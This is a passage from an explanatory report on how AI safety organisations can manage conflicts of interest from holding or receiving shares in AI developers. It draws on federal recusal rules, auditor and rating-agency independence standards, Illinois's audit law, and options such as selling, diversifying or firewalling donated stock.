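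1. The matter affects only the organisation's investments, and not the organisation directly.
2. The official has no role in investment decisions beyond helping to choose broad categories, such as shares or bonds.
3. The organisation has no relationship with the company except as an investor and an ordinary customer.

In the regulation's example, a Federal Reserve employee is also a director of a charity whose endowment includes shares in a computer company. He may take part in the Federal Reserve's purchases of that company's software as long as he doesn't help pick the charity's investments.

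A safety nonprofit would often fail conditions that the tree charity meets. Suppose an official sits unpaid on the board of a nonprofit with $50 million of Anthropic shares, and her agency is considering whether to use Claude. If the nonprofit tests Anthropic's unreleased models under an agreement with the company, it is more than an investor, so the third condition is not met. If the agency is instead drafting a rule requiring developers to hire outside evaluators, the first condition is not met either, because the nonprofit might get the work.

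The exemption exists for officials with a second role at a charity, so it doesn't govern the charity's own work. A safety organisation can still use its reasoning when deciding how far to trust itself with an endowment. The exemption covers a charity's shares only when the official takes no part in the charity's investment decisions and the charity has no other business with the company.

The regulation does not attribute a donor's shares to the people who depend on the donor. A group that expects $3 million from Anthropic's staff would have no financial interest in Anthropic under most of these definitions. Federal ethics rules have a broader test for such cases, which is whether a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. For example, a government lawyer whose wife has a salaried job at a company he is suing might have no disqualifying interest, but he must still apply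 that test.

### David Sacks's waivers

An official whose holdings exceed the limits can ask for an individual waiver. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, received two while he was the White House's AI and crypto adviser. He sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Most start-up shares are unlisted, so the dollar exemptions would not have covered them.

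David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, received two ethics waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. The crypto waiver, dated March 5, 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That let him work on rules for the whole industry, but not on a decision about a specific company he had invested in. If the AI waiver had the same scope, he could help write a national AI law but not award a contract to a start-up in which he held a stake.

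The White House argued in the waivers that Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), which quotes this reasoning, also notes that he took no pay for the job. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that they were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous, objective analysis. In a letter about the crypto waiver, members of the Senate Banking Committee complained that his financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the facts the waiver relied on.

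Clark and the senators have the stronger argument, at least on procedure. Whether $10 million is "substantial" depends on what else Sacks owns, and the public had no way to find out, though the White House may have been right that his remaining stakes were small relative to his wealth. The waiver also came a month after President Trump fired the head of the Office of Government Ethics, The Lever reported.

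Selling xAI removed an obvious reason for Sacks to favour one developer over Anthropic, but it left him with a particular interest in the industry's rules. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a critical profile from the Revolving Door Project, lists Replit, an AI coding start-up, among Craft's investments. Such companies gain when developers' models become cheaper and when state laws leave small firms alone. When Sacks said that state rules were damaging start-ups, he was defending the sort of company he owned. He may well have believed it, and he kept criticising Anthropic after he left the post. But spreading a holding across hundreds of start-ups does not by itself make it neutral.

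His case also shows how much recusal depends on enforcement. His appointment limited him to 130 days of work a year, and the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) announced an inquiry by members of Congress into whether he had exceeded that. He resigned in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Across the government, Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026), in *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, found less compliance with ethics rules in 2025 and a persistent failure to report and prosecute violations.

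### Rules that forbid the shares altogether

Some employees' work involves the same companies so often that recusing them case by case would leave them with little to do. Federal agencies can therefore ban certain holdings under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2635.403 Prohibited financial interests*. The office that supervises national banks forbids certain employees to own shares in commercial banks. If one of them buys $2,000 of bank shares anyway, the $15,000 exemption does not apply, under the Code's *§ 2640.204 Prohibited financial interests*. An organisation that only evaluates AI developers is more like a bank supervisor than an ordinary agency, so banning its evaluators from owning developers' shares seems more natural than setting a $15,000 limit.

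Financial auditors work under a similar ban. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 2-01, an accounting firm is not independent if the firm or anyone on the audit team has any direct financial interest in the client, even a single share. The ban also covers the team's superiors, partners in the lead partner's office, and their immediate families. A small stake in a diversified fund that owns the client's shares is acceptable.

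The auditor rule does not specifically ban owning a client's competitor, though its general standard of impartiality could cover an extreme case. That is probably good enough for accounts, because an auditor checks one company's books and does not rank it against another. A safety organisation that ranks AI developers against each other also needs a specific ban on its raters owning stakes in a rated developer's competitors, which it would lack if it copied the auditor rule word for word.

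The European Union's rules for credit rating agencies cover owners as well as staff. An agency may not rate a company if someone who owns at least 10% of the agency, or otherwise has significant influence over it, also owns at least 10% of the company. If an owner has at least 5% of each, the agency may issue the rating but must disclose the overlap. Holdings in diversified funds generally don't count.

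The limits would catch few of the ties that appeared to affect Moody's ratings. Berkshire Hathaway owned enough of Moody's to trigger the ban, but it could have had a very large investment in an issuer without owning 10% of it. The threshold is harder to reach in AI, where even an Anthropic co-founder has only about 1.4% of the company. A safety nonprofit can still use the idea of significant influence, which could describe a donor who provides half its budget. For example, it could disclose the AI holdings of any donor who provides more than 10% of its budget, and let someone else grade any developer in which that donor has a large investment.

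Anthropic bans members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, from owning Anthropic equity. That removes their most direct reason to put the share price ahead of the company's mission. But the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is also a manager of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. He doesn't own the fund's shares, but the amount he may one day help to give away depends on their price. Under the American rule that attributes an organisation's interests to its directors, the fund's stake would probably count as his own financial interest.

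### Outside auditors in Illinois and the White House Accord

AI developers will soon need outside auditors, and safety nonprofits are among the few organisations with the skills to do the work. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety framework requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. An auditor can show the required competence by having employed or contracted with experts in the safety of advanced models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

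On a plain reading, a nonprofit with $1 million of Anthropic shares could not audit Anthropic but could audit OpenAI. It would then have private access to Anthropic's main competitor and a financial reason to find fault with it. The federal drug reviewer would have to step aside with a stake of $25,000.

The effect on grants is less clear. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the rule as allowing no financial interest between auditor and developer other than payment for the service, which might exclude a nonprofit that receives grants from the developer. Gifts from the developer's employees may well fall outside the rule because they come from separate people. The law could also be too broad. Under a literal reading, an auditor who owns an ordinary index fund has a financial interest in Google, and somebody will have to decide whether that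 counts.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is looser. Its signatories agreed to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess whether their safety controls work and report to an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures, and mentions no test of independence. The commitments are voluntary. The companies have promised to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

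Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" and criticises what the headline calls a giant loophole in the deal. The question is a good one, though her firm sells accredited AI assessments and so she has a commercial interest in the answer, which Fortune disclosed above the article. A nonprofit that a developer approaches in December 2026 can't use the Accord to determine whether its shares are a problem, and would be wise to apply a stricter test than Illinois's.

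### A procedure for a safety organisation

The federal method needs changes before a nonprofit can use it, mainly to cover competitors and gifts. This version would work for a group with a few dozen staff:

1. Staff, board members and outside reviewers tell one named person what they and their immediate families own in AI companies and AI funds, and whether they are discussing a job with a developer. That person also keeps a list of the organisation's own shares, its main donors' known holdings and any large gifts it expects.
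2. Before work starts, the named person decides whether the matter concerns specific developers or all of them. A general rule counts as specific if its details would clearly favour one developer, such as a revenue threshold set just above Anthropic's.
3. In a specific-party matter, anyone with more than $15,000 of shares in any affected developer steps aside, whether or not that developer is the one under review. In a general matter, the limits are $25,000 in one developer and $50,000 in all AI shares and AI funds together. Unlisted shares count at their latest known price.
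4. Someone who steps aside does not draft, edit, supervise or approve the work, or choose who does it. Telling the team how much money is left in its budget is fine.
5. If the director steps aside, a board member without a stake takes over the final decision, and the team reports to that board member until the work is finished.
6. The published work names the people who stepped aside and the developer concerned.

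The limit for AI funds in specific-party matters is the federal limit of $50,000. A fund that held every AI developer in proportion to its value would need no limit in those matters, but a fund of listed shares cannot do that while OpenAI remains unlisted.

Counting unlisted shares by value departs from the federal rule, which has no exemption for them. Without the change, someone with $500 of OpenAI shares would have to step aside while a colleague with $14,000 of Anthropic shares carried on.

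The fourth step matters most for directors. Under the federal regulation, actively supervising a subordinate's work counts as taking part, and a single approval at a critical stage can count too. A director who signs off on the final grades without reading the evidence is therefore taking part, as is one who hears that OpenAI's grade is about to rise and asks for another month of checking.

Recusal can deprive a small organisation of expertise it needs. Suppose a group has 12 staff, three of whom used to work at Anthropic and still have its shares. If one of the three is the group's only expert on computer security and steps aside, the group can't judge an important part of a developer's record. It could hire an outside expert for that part, or its board could grant a waiver. The Sacks case suggests that the waiver should state the value of the shares, the decisions it covers and the date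 it ends. The group should publish it with the work.

Having people step aside doesn't solve the problem when the organisation itself owns the shares, because everyone's future salary depends on them to some extent and nobody inside can take over the decision. The organisation can give an outside panel the final say over both the criteria and the grades, and agree in advance to publish the result unchanged. A panel isn't practical for every comment on a bill, so in those cases the organisation can either disclose the size of its holding and its best estimate of how the bill would affect that holding, or stay silent. Selling the shares is a more complete remedy.

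Large expected gifts cause the same difficulty because they affect the whole staff. A group that depends on such gifts should treat them as it would shares it owned. It can also keep the people who raise money from Anthropic's employees away from drafts about AI developers, just as the charity exemption separates investment decisions from other work.

Choosing research topics is the hardest decision to classify. Under the federal regulation, deciding to spend more on prosecuting white-collar crime is broad policy, and officials can take part regardless of what they own. Choosing between studying biological weapons and studying how models reason is similar. But choosing to examine OpenAI's security and not Anthropic's is a decision about named companies, even if the annual plan lists it under "research priorities".

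The table applies the procedure to three people and to an organisation that owns shares. "Outside panel" means people without a stake make the decision.

| Decision | Person with $20,000 of Anthropic shares | Person with $60,000 in an AI fund | Person with $200,000 in a whole-market fund | Organisation with $5 million of Anthropic shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading Anthropic or a rival | Steps aside | Steps aside | Takes part | Outside panel |
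| Commenting on a bill that treats all large developers alike | Takes part | Steps aside | Takes part | States its holding and likely gain or loss, or stays silent |
| Proposing a threshold that would exempt Anthropic | Steps aside | Steps aside | Takes part | Outside panel, or stays silent |
| Supporting a pause by every developer | Takes part | Steps aside | Takes part | States its holding and likely gain or loss, or stays silent |
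| Choosing between broad research topics | Takes part | Takes part | Takes part | Decides as usual and states its holding |
| Choosing which developer to investigate | Steps aside | Steps aside | Takes part | Outside panel |

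## Selling, diversifying or keeping a stake in one developer

An organisation can often avoid a conflict of interest by not holding the shares, which also leaves it with far fewer recusals to manage. Suppose a safety group has just received $100 million of shares in A, the largest of the three invented developers. The table shows what the group would gain or lose from the bad grade, the pause and the licensing rule in the earlier example, depending on what it does with the shares.

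| What the group does with $100m of A | Bad grade moves $60bn from A to B | Pause cuts every developer by 20% | Licensing rule favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the shares, or sells them for cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges them all for a sector-wide holding | 0 | −$20.0m | −$5.0m |
| Exchanges half for a sector-wide holding | −$2.0m | −$20.0m | −$1.2m |
| Exchanges them for a fund without AI companies | About 0 | Small gain or loss | Small gain or loss |
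| Exchanges them for equal sums in A, B and C | +$0.67m | −$20.0m | −$7.5m |
| Keeps them and buys another $100m of B and C | 0 | −$40.0m | −$10.0m |
| Keeps them, or gives them to a manager who has not sold | −$4.0m | −$20.0m | +$2.6m |

### Refusing the shares or selling them for cash

Refusing the gift removes both the rivalry effect and the sector effect. The group gives up $100 million, or ten years' budget if it spends $10 million a year. Refusing on principle also ends the group's hope of further gifts from the same people, which selling the stake can't do.

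METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees is a rule of this kind. METR accepts gifts of shares from other donors, so on a plain reading of the ban it could take $1 million of Anthropic shares from a retired banker but not $100 in cash from an Anthropic engineer. METR also promises to disclose, in its assessments of companies, any conflict of interest it has not managed to remove.

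The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, takes no corporate money from frontier developers and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees. Apollo Research's published norms bar grants from the companies it evaluates but don't mention gifts from their staff. These rules restrict who may give but set no deadline for selling donated shares. That leaves a gap, because Anthropic shares create the same rivalry effect whether or not the donor works at Anthropic.

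METR could keep its rule because it had many other donors. A new group whose only large donation offer comes from Anthropic's staff has a harder choice. If the most careful groups refuse such donations and less careful ones accept them, the field could also end up with worse evaluators than if every group had accepted them and sold the shares.

Selling for cash removes the same two effects and lets the group keep the money. The group gives up any further rise in A's price and needs to earn enough interest to keep up with inflation. It may still want to please the donor in the hope of a second gift, but the donor can't take back the $100 million if they dislike the group's next report.

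A sale of this size would barely affect the market, since $100 million is less than 0.01% of A's value. But if an evaluator sells its Anthropic shares a month after testing an unreleased model, outsiders may take the sale as a verdict on the model or suspect insider trading. A group can avoid this by publishing a policy of selling all donated shares within, say, ten trading days of being allowed to. Outsiders then can't infer anything about A from the sale, because the group would have sold anyway.

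### Exchanging the stake for other shares

Exchanging a stake in one developer for a sector-wide holding removes the rivalry effect but not the sector effect. This helps a group that grades developers a great deal, but it doesn't help a group that campaigns for a pause. A tax-exempt charity would pay little more than the trading fees to make the exchange.

Exchanging only half of the stake halves the rivalry effect. The group then owns $75 million of A, $16.7 million of B and $8.3 million of C. After A's bad grade, it loses $3 million on A and gains $1 million on B, a net loss of $2 million. If it sold half for cash instead, the grade would also cost it $2 million, but a pause would cost it $10 million rather than $20 million.

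A fund without AI companies removes the rivalry effect and most of the sector effect. Some effective altruists want safety donors to sell all their AI shares, and compare donors who keep them to climate donors who own oil companies. The fund still has links to AI through banks that lend to data centres and firms that build them. It also contains businesses that AI threatens, such as translation agencies, which might gain from a pause. If a pause raised the fund's value by 1%, the group would gain $1 million. The group would then have a financial interest in a pause, though a much smaller one than the interest a stake in A gives it in avoiding one. The group also misses out on AI's growth, and somebody has to decide whether a company like Caterpillar counts as an AI company. Government bonds avoid most of these problems but usually grow more slowly.

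Whether buying shares in A's rivals makes the group neutral depends on the amounts. Suppose the group exchanges its stake for $33.3 million in each of A, B and C. When the bad grade takes 4% off A and adds 6% to B, the group loses $1.33 million on A and gains $2 million on B, so it earns about $0.67 million from A's bad grade. The $60 billion that A loses and B gains is a larger percentage of B because B is smaller.

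Investing equal sums always weights a holding towards smaller developers, because $33.3 million buys three times as large a fraction of C as of A. If the $60 billion had gone to C instead, C would have risen 12% and the group would have gained $2.67 million. A rater with equal stakes therefore has a reason to rate the leader harshly and the smallest developer leniently. Only a holding in proportion to market value is neutral, and it mostly stays in proportion without further trading, since each stake's value rises and falls with its developer's.

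The group could instead keep all its shares in A and use other money to buy shares in the rivals. To cancel the rivalry effect, it would need $66.7 million of B and $33.3 million of C. Its total stake in AI would then be $200 million, and a pause would cost it $40 million. A group that started with $100 million of C, the smallest developer, would have to spend far more, buying $300 million of A and $200 million of B.

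Nobody can buy a properly proportional holding of the real developers in December 2026:

- **Anthropic** trades on the Nasdaq exchange.
- **Google DeepMind** and **Meta's AI lab** belong to listed companies, Alphabet and Meta, but anyone who buys those shares also buys two huge advertising businesses.
- **xAI** belongs to SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected to be public before Anthropic.
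- **OpenAI** has no listed shares. Its listing was still ahead when Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, wrote about it in October.

OpenAI is the most serious omission from a fund of listed AI companies, because a rater who holds the fund still has an interest in OpenAI doing badly. Until OpenAI lists, selling the stake for cash or bonds is a more reliable remedy than switching to such a fund.

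### Tax, donor conditions and lock-ups

Tax is rarely a good reason for an American charity to keep donated shares. A public charity, which is funded by many donors or by the public, generally owes no tax on the gain when it sells. A private foundation, which usually has one family or company behind it, pays 1.39% tax on its net investment income, which includes the gain over the price the donor paid. If an early employee's shares cost almost nothing, a foundation that sells them for $100 million owes up to about $1.39 million.

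Before it receives the shares, a charity should still avoid any binding promise to sell them. If it is already legally obliged to sell when the gift is made, the tax authorities may treat the donor as the seller and tax the donor on the gain. A general policy of selling promptly doesn't normally create that problem, because the charity remains free to change its mind.

A donor may want the opposite, for example that the charity keep the shares for five years. A charity that accepts such a condition in writing generally has to honour it, so it needs to raise any objection before the gift. A ban on selling can reduce the donor's tax deduction, which the charity can point out when negotiating. If the donor still insists, the charity has to choose between refusing the gift and accepting five years of conflict.

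Lock-ups can impose a similar wait even when everyone wants to sell, because a recipient often has to take on the donor's lock-up. Lock-up agreements usually also forbid hedges, such as options that pay out when the price falls. The shares can lose much of their value during the wait. Canelakes noted that Anthropic's shares swung by more than $30 in their first three trading sessions. Shares worth $100 million at the opening price of $111.50 were worth about $78.6 million by the third day's close. A group that had already hired staff based on the higher figure would have had to find about $21 million elsewhere.

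Several safety organisations were counting on grants from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, when FTX failed in 2022. Creditors later sought to recover money already paid out. Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's detection work, told Transformer that donations from Anthropic's employees would not face such claims even if the AI industry collapsed, because the employees earned their shares legitimately. That protects a group that has sold its donated shares, but a group still holding them might be left with shares worth very little.

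Unlisted shares are harder still to sell, because the company can control who transfers them and when. For years, OpenAI did not let its staff donate shares to charity. It then told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could take part in a donation round (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*). A charity that receives such shares may have to wait for a sale that OpenAI permits, or for the listing.

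A donor can spare the charity most of this by giving the shares to a donor-advised fund, which can sell them and grant the charity cash. The charity never owns the shares, but it still has a reason to please the donor, who recommends the next grant. Pollard reported that Anthropic already works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy.

### Handing control to an independent manager

An independent manager decides when to sell the shares and what to buy with the proceeds. This helps an evaluator with confidential access, because nobody who has read the confidential material chooses the date of a sale. The manager charges a fee, perhaps 0.5% a year, or $500,000 on $100 million, and the group loses some ability to plan its budget.

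The arrangement does not by itself remove either effect, because the group knows what it handed over. On the first day, the manager holds $100 million of A, and a bad grade for A would still cost the group $4 million. If the director thinks six months later that there is an even chance the manager has sold everything, the expected cost falls to $2 million. She is less sure how much her organisation stands to lose, but she still knows that its interest lies with A. If the group's investments jump in the same week as A's share price, she can also guess that the manager hasn't sold.

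American ethics law applies the same principle to officials' blind trusts, in which a trustee manages investments without telling the owner what they are. An official who puts shares into one still has a conflict of interest until the trustee reports that the trust has disposed of them or that they are worth less than $1,000.

To solve the problem, the group has to require the manager to sell all of A by a fixed date and confirm when the sale is complete. The sale then solves the problem, and the manager's main added benefit is to guard against insider trading and keep the group from knowing what replaced the shares.

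### Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer and the proposed firewall

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal gain from their Anthropic stake when they transferred it to an unnamed nonprofit. But changing the owner doesn't reduce the rivalry effect or the sector effect. The nonprofit now has both, and would have to sell the shares to remove them.

Jason, the Effective Altruism Forum commenter, didn't describe how his firewall between funders with Anthropic ties and grantmakers would operate, but a serious version would probably need four rules:

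1. The donor gives the shares irrevocably to a separate charity, which sells them on a fixed timetable.
2. The charity sets its grant budget several years ahead, so that one unpopular grant can't shrink it.
3. People who own no shares in AI developers, and do not answer to the donor, choose the recipients.
4. The donor learns of each grant when the public does.

Under these rules, a group could publish a harsh report on Anthropic without risking this year's grant or next year's. The first rule is important because without it, the grantmakers' future budget would depend on Anthropic's share price, however little contact they had with the donor.

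The firewall would be weaker against slower kinds of influence. The donor could still decide not to give more money when the first gift ran out. Grantmakers would know roughly where the money came from, and in a small field many of them would have friends at Anthropic. They may also share its staff's views about which research is useful, which no rule about contact with donors can change.

Pooled funds already provide some of this separation. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has set up funds that outside donors can join for particular causes, including AI safety, and that it seeks people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, offers something similar, and METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters. An Anthropic employee could therefore give to a pooled fund whose managers later chose METR. On a plain reading, METR's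 donation rule would allow this as long as the employee had not directed the money there. Whether that is a good outcome depends on the donor's share of the fund, because managers can ignore the wishes of a donor who supplies 5% of the money but probably not those of one who supplies 60%.

### The case for keeping the shares

If a group keeps its shares and discloses them, both effects remain. Disclosure is easy and lets readers allow for the group's stake, but the owners' stakes in Moody's were public and investors apparently didn't allow for them. While it holds the shares, the group must also let outsiders make its decisions about named developers.

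The best argument for accepting all this is the possible return. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, when, according to Transformer, buyers were reportedly struggling to find employees willing to sell. Nine months later the company listed at about $1.5 trillion. The share price rose by less than the valuation, which roughly quadrupled, because the company had issued new shares in between. But a charity that sold in February would still have missed a large gain, which could have paid for years of safety research.

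That describes 2026 fairly well but doesn't help much in predicting 2027. Today's price already includes the growth that investors expect, so a group that keeps its stake in A for the returns must believe it can predict A's growth better than they can. If its confidence comes from confidential access to A's models, it may not be allowed to trade on what it has learned. A group that is optimistic only about AI in general can invest across the sector instead of betting on one company.

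AI safety organisations have a further reason to sell, because much of their other funding already depends on Anthropic's share price. In this invented example, A's shares are equally likely to double or become worthless. If they double, safety donors are rich and have already funded the best projects, so another $1 million buys one unit of useful work. If they become worthless, money is scarce and $1 million buys three units. A group that keeps $100 million of A's shares has $200 million half the time and nothing otherwise, so it expects 100 units of work. A group that sells has the same expected wealth, but it has $100 million in both cases and so expects 200 units.

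Shareholders also have to turn their shares into cash before they can spend the money. Tallinn has acknowledged that this illiquidity is a big constraint on his giving, and added that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if advanced AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing will ease the illiquidity for its own shareholders if they sell once the lock-ups end.

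A second reason to keep the shares is that shareholders can vote and ask questions. Anthropic's voting rules leave a small owner with almost no power, though this reason might matter more at some other companies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and Anthropic told investors that the co-founders, who hold a majority of the general vote, would also hold a majority in the election of the remaining directors. A group with $100 million of ordinary shares would have less than 0.01% of that vote, and none if its shares came from the matching programme. A single Class A share, which costs around $90, is enough to give a group a shareholder's standing at the annual meeting. Evaluators such as METR have learned far more through access agreements than they could from such a small vote.

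The third argument is that safety work needs more money if AI advances quickly, so its funders should own assets that rise in value when it does. Investors call this mission hedging. For example, an environmental charity might buy oil shares so that it has more to spend if the world burns more oil than expected.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* tested the idea for AI. It measured progress by the industry's revenue, models' benchmark scores and forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The returns of a simple hedging portfolio had a correlation of at most 0.3 with progress, so progress accounted for at most about 9% of their variation. Under most of the assumptions tested, an extra dollar did more good in an ordinary portfolio that balanced risk against return and used some borrowed money. A custom contract that paid out when AI progressed would track progress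 better but would probably cost too much. A better-designed portfolio, perhaps one holding shares in the developers themselves, might also beat 0.3, but Anthropic's few weeks of trading are too short a record to test this.

Even if AI shares turn out to be a good hedge, a stake in one developer is a bad one. Suppose B makes a breakthrough that raises the whole sector's value by 40%, to $4,200 billion, while A's share of the sector falls from 50% to 30%. A is then worth $1,260 billion, and the group with $100 million of A has lost $16 million just as AI speeds up. The same $100 million spread across the sector would have gained $40 million. If the group had kept A because it considered A the most careful developer, it would be short of money when a less careful one had taken the lead.

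A sector-wide holding is the better hedge, but it keeps the whole sector effect. A group that campaigned for a pause would be richer if its campaign failed. Supporters of mission hedging favor this arrangement because the group would then need more money for other safety work. But the group would still have to persuade everyone else that it was trying its hardest to win.
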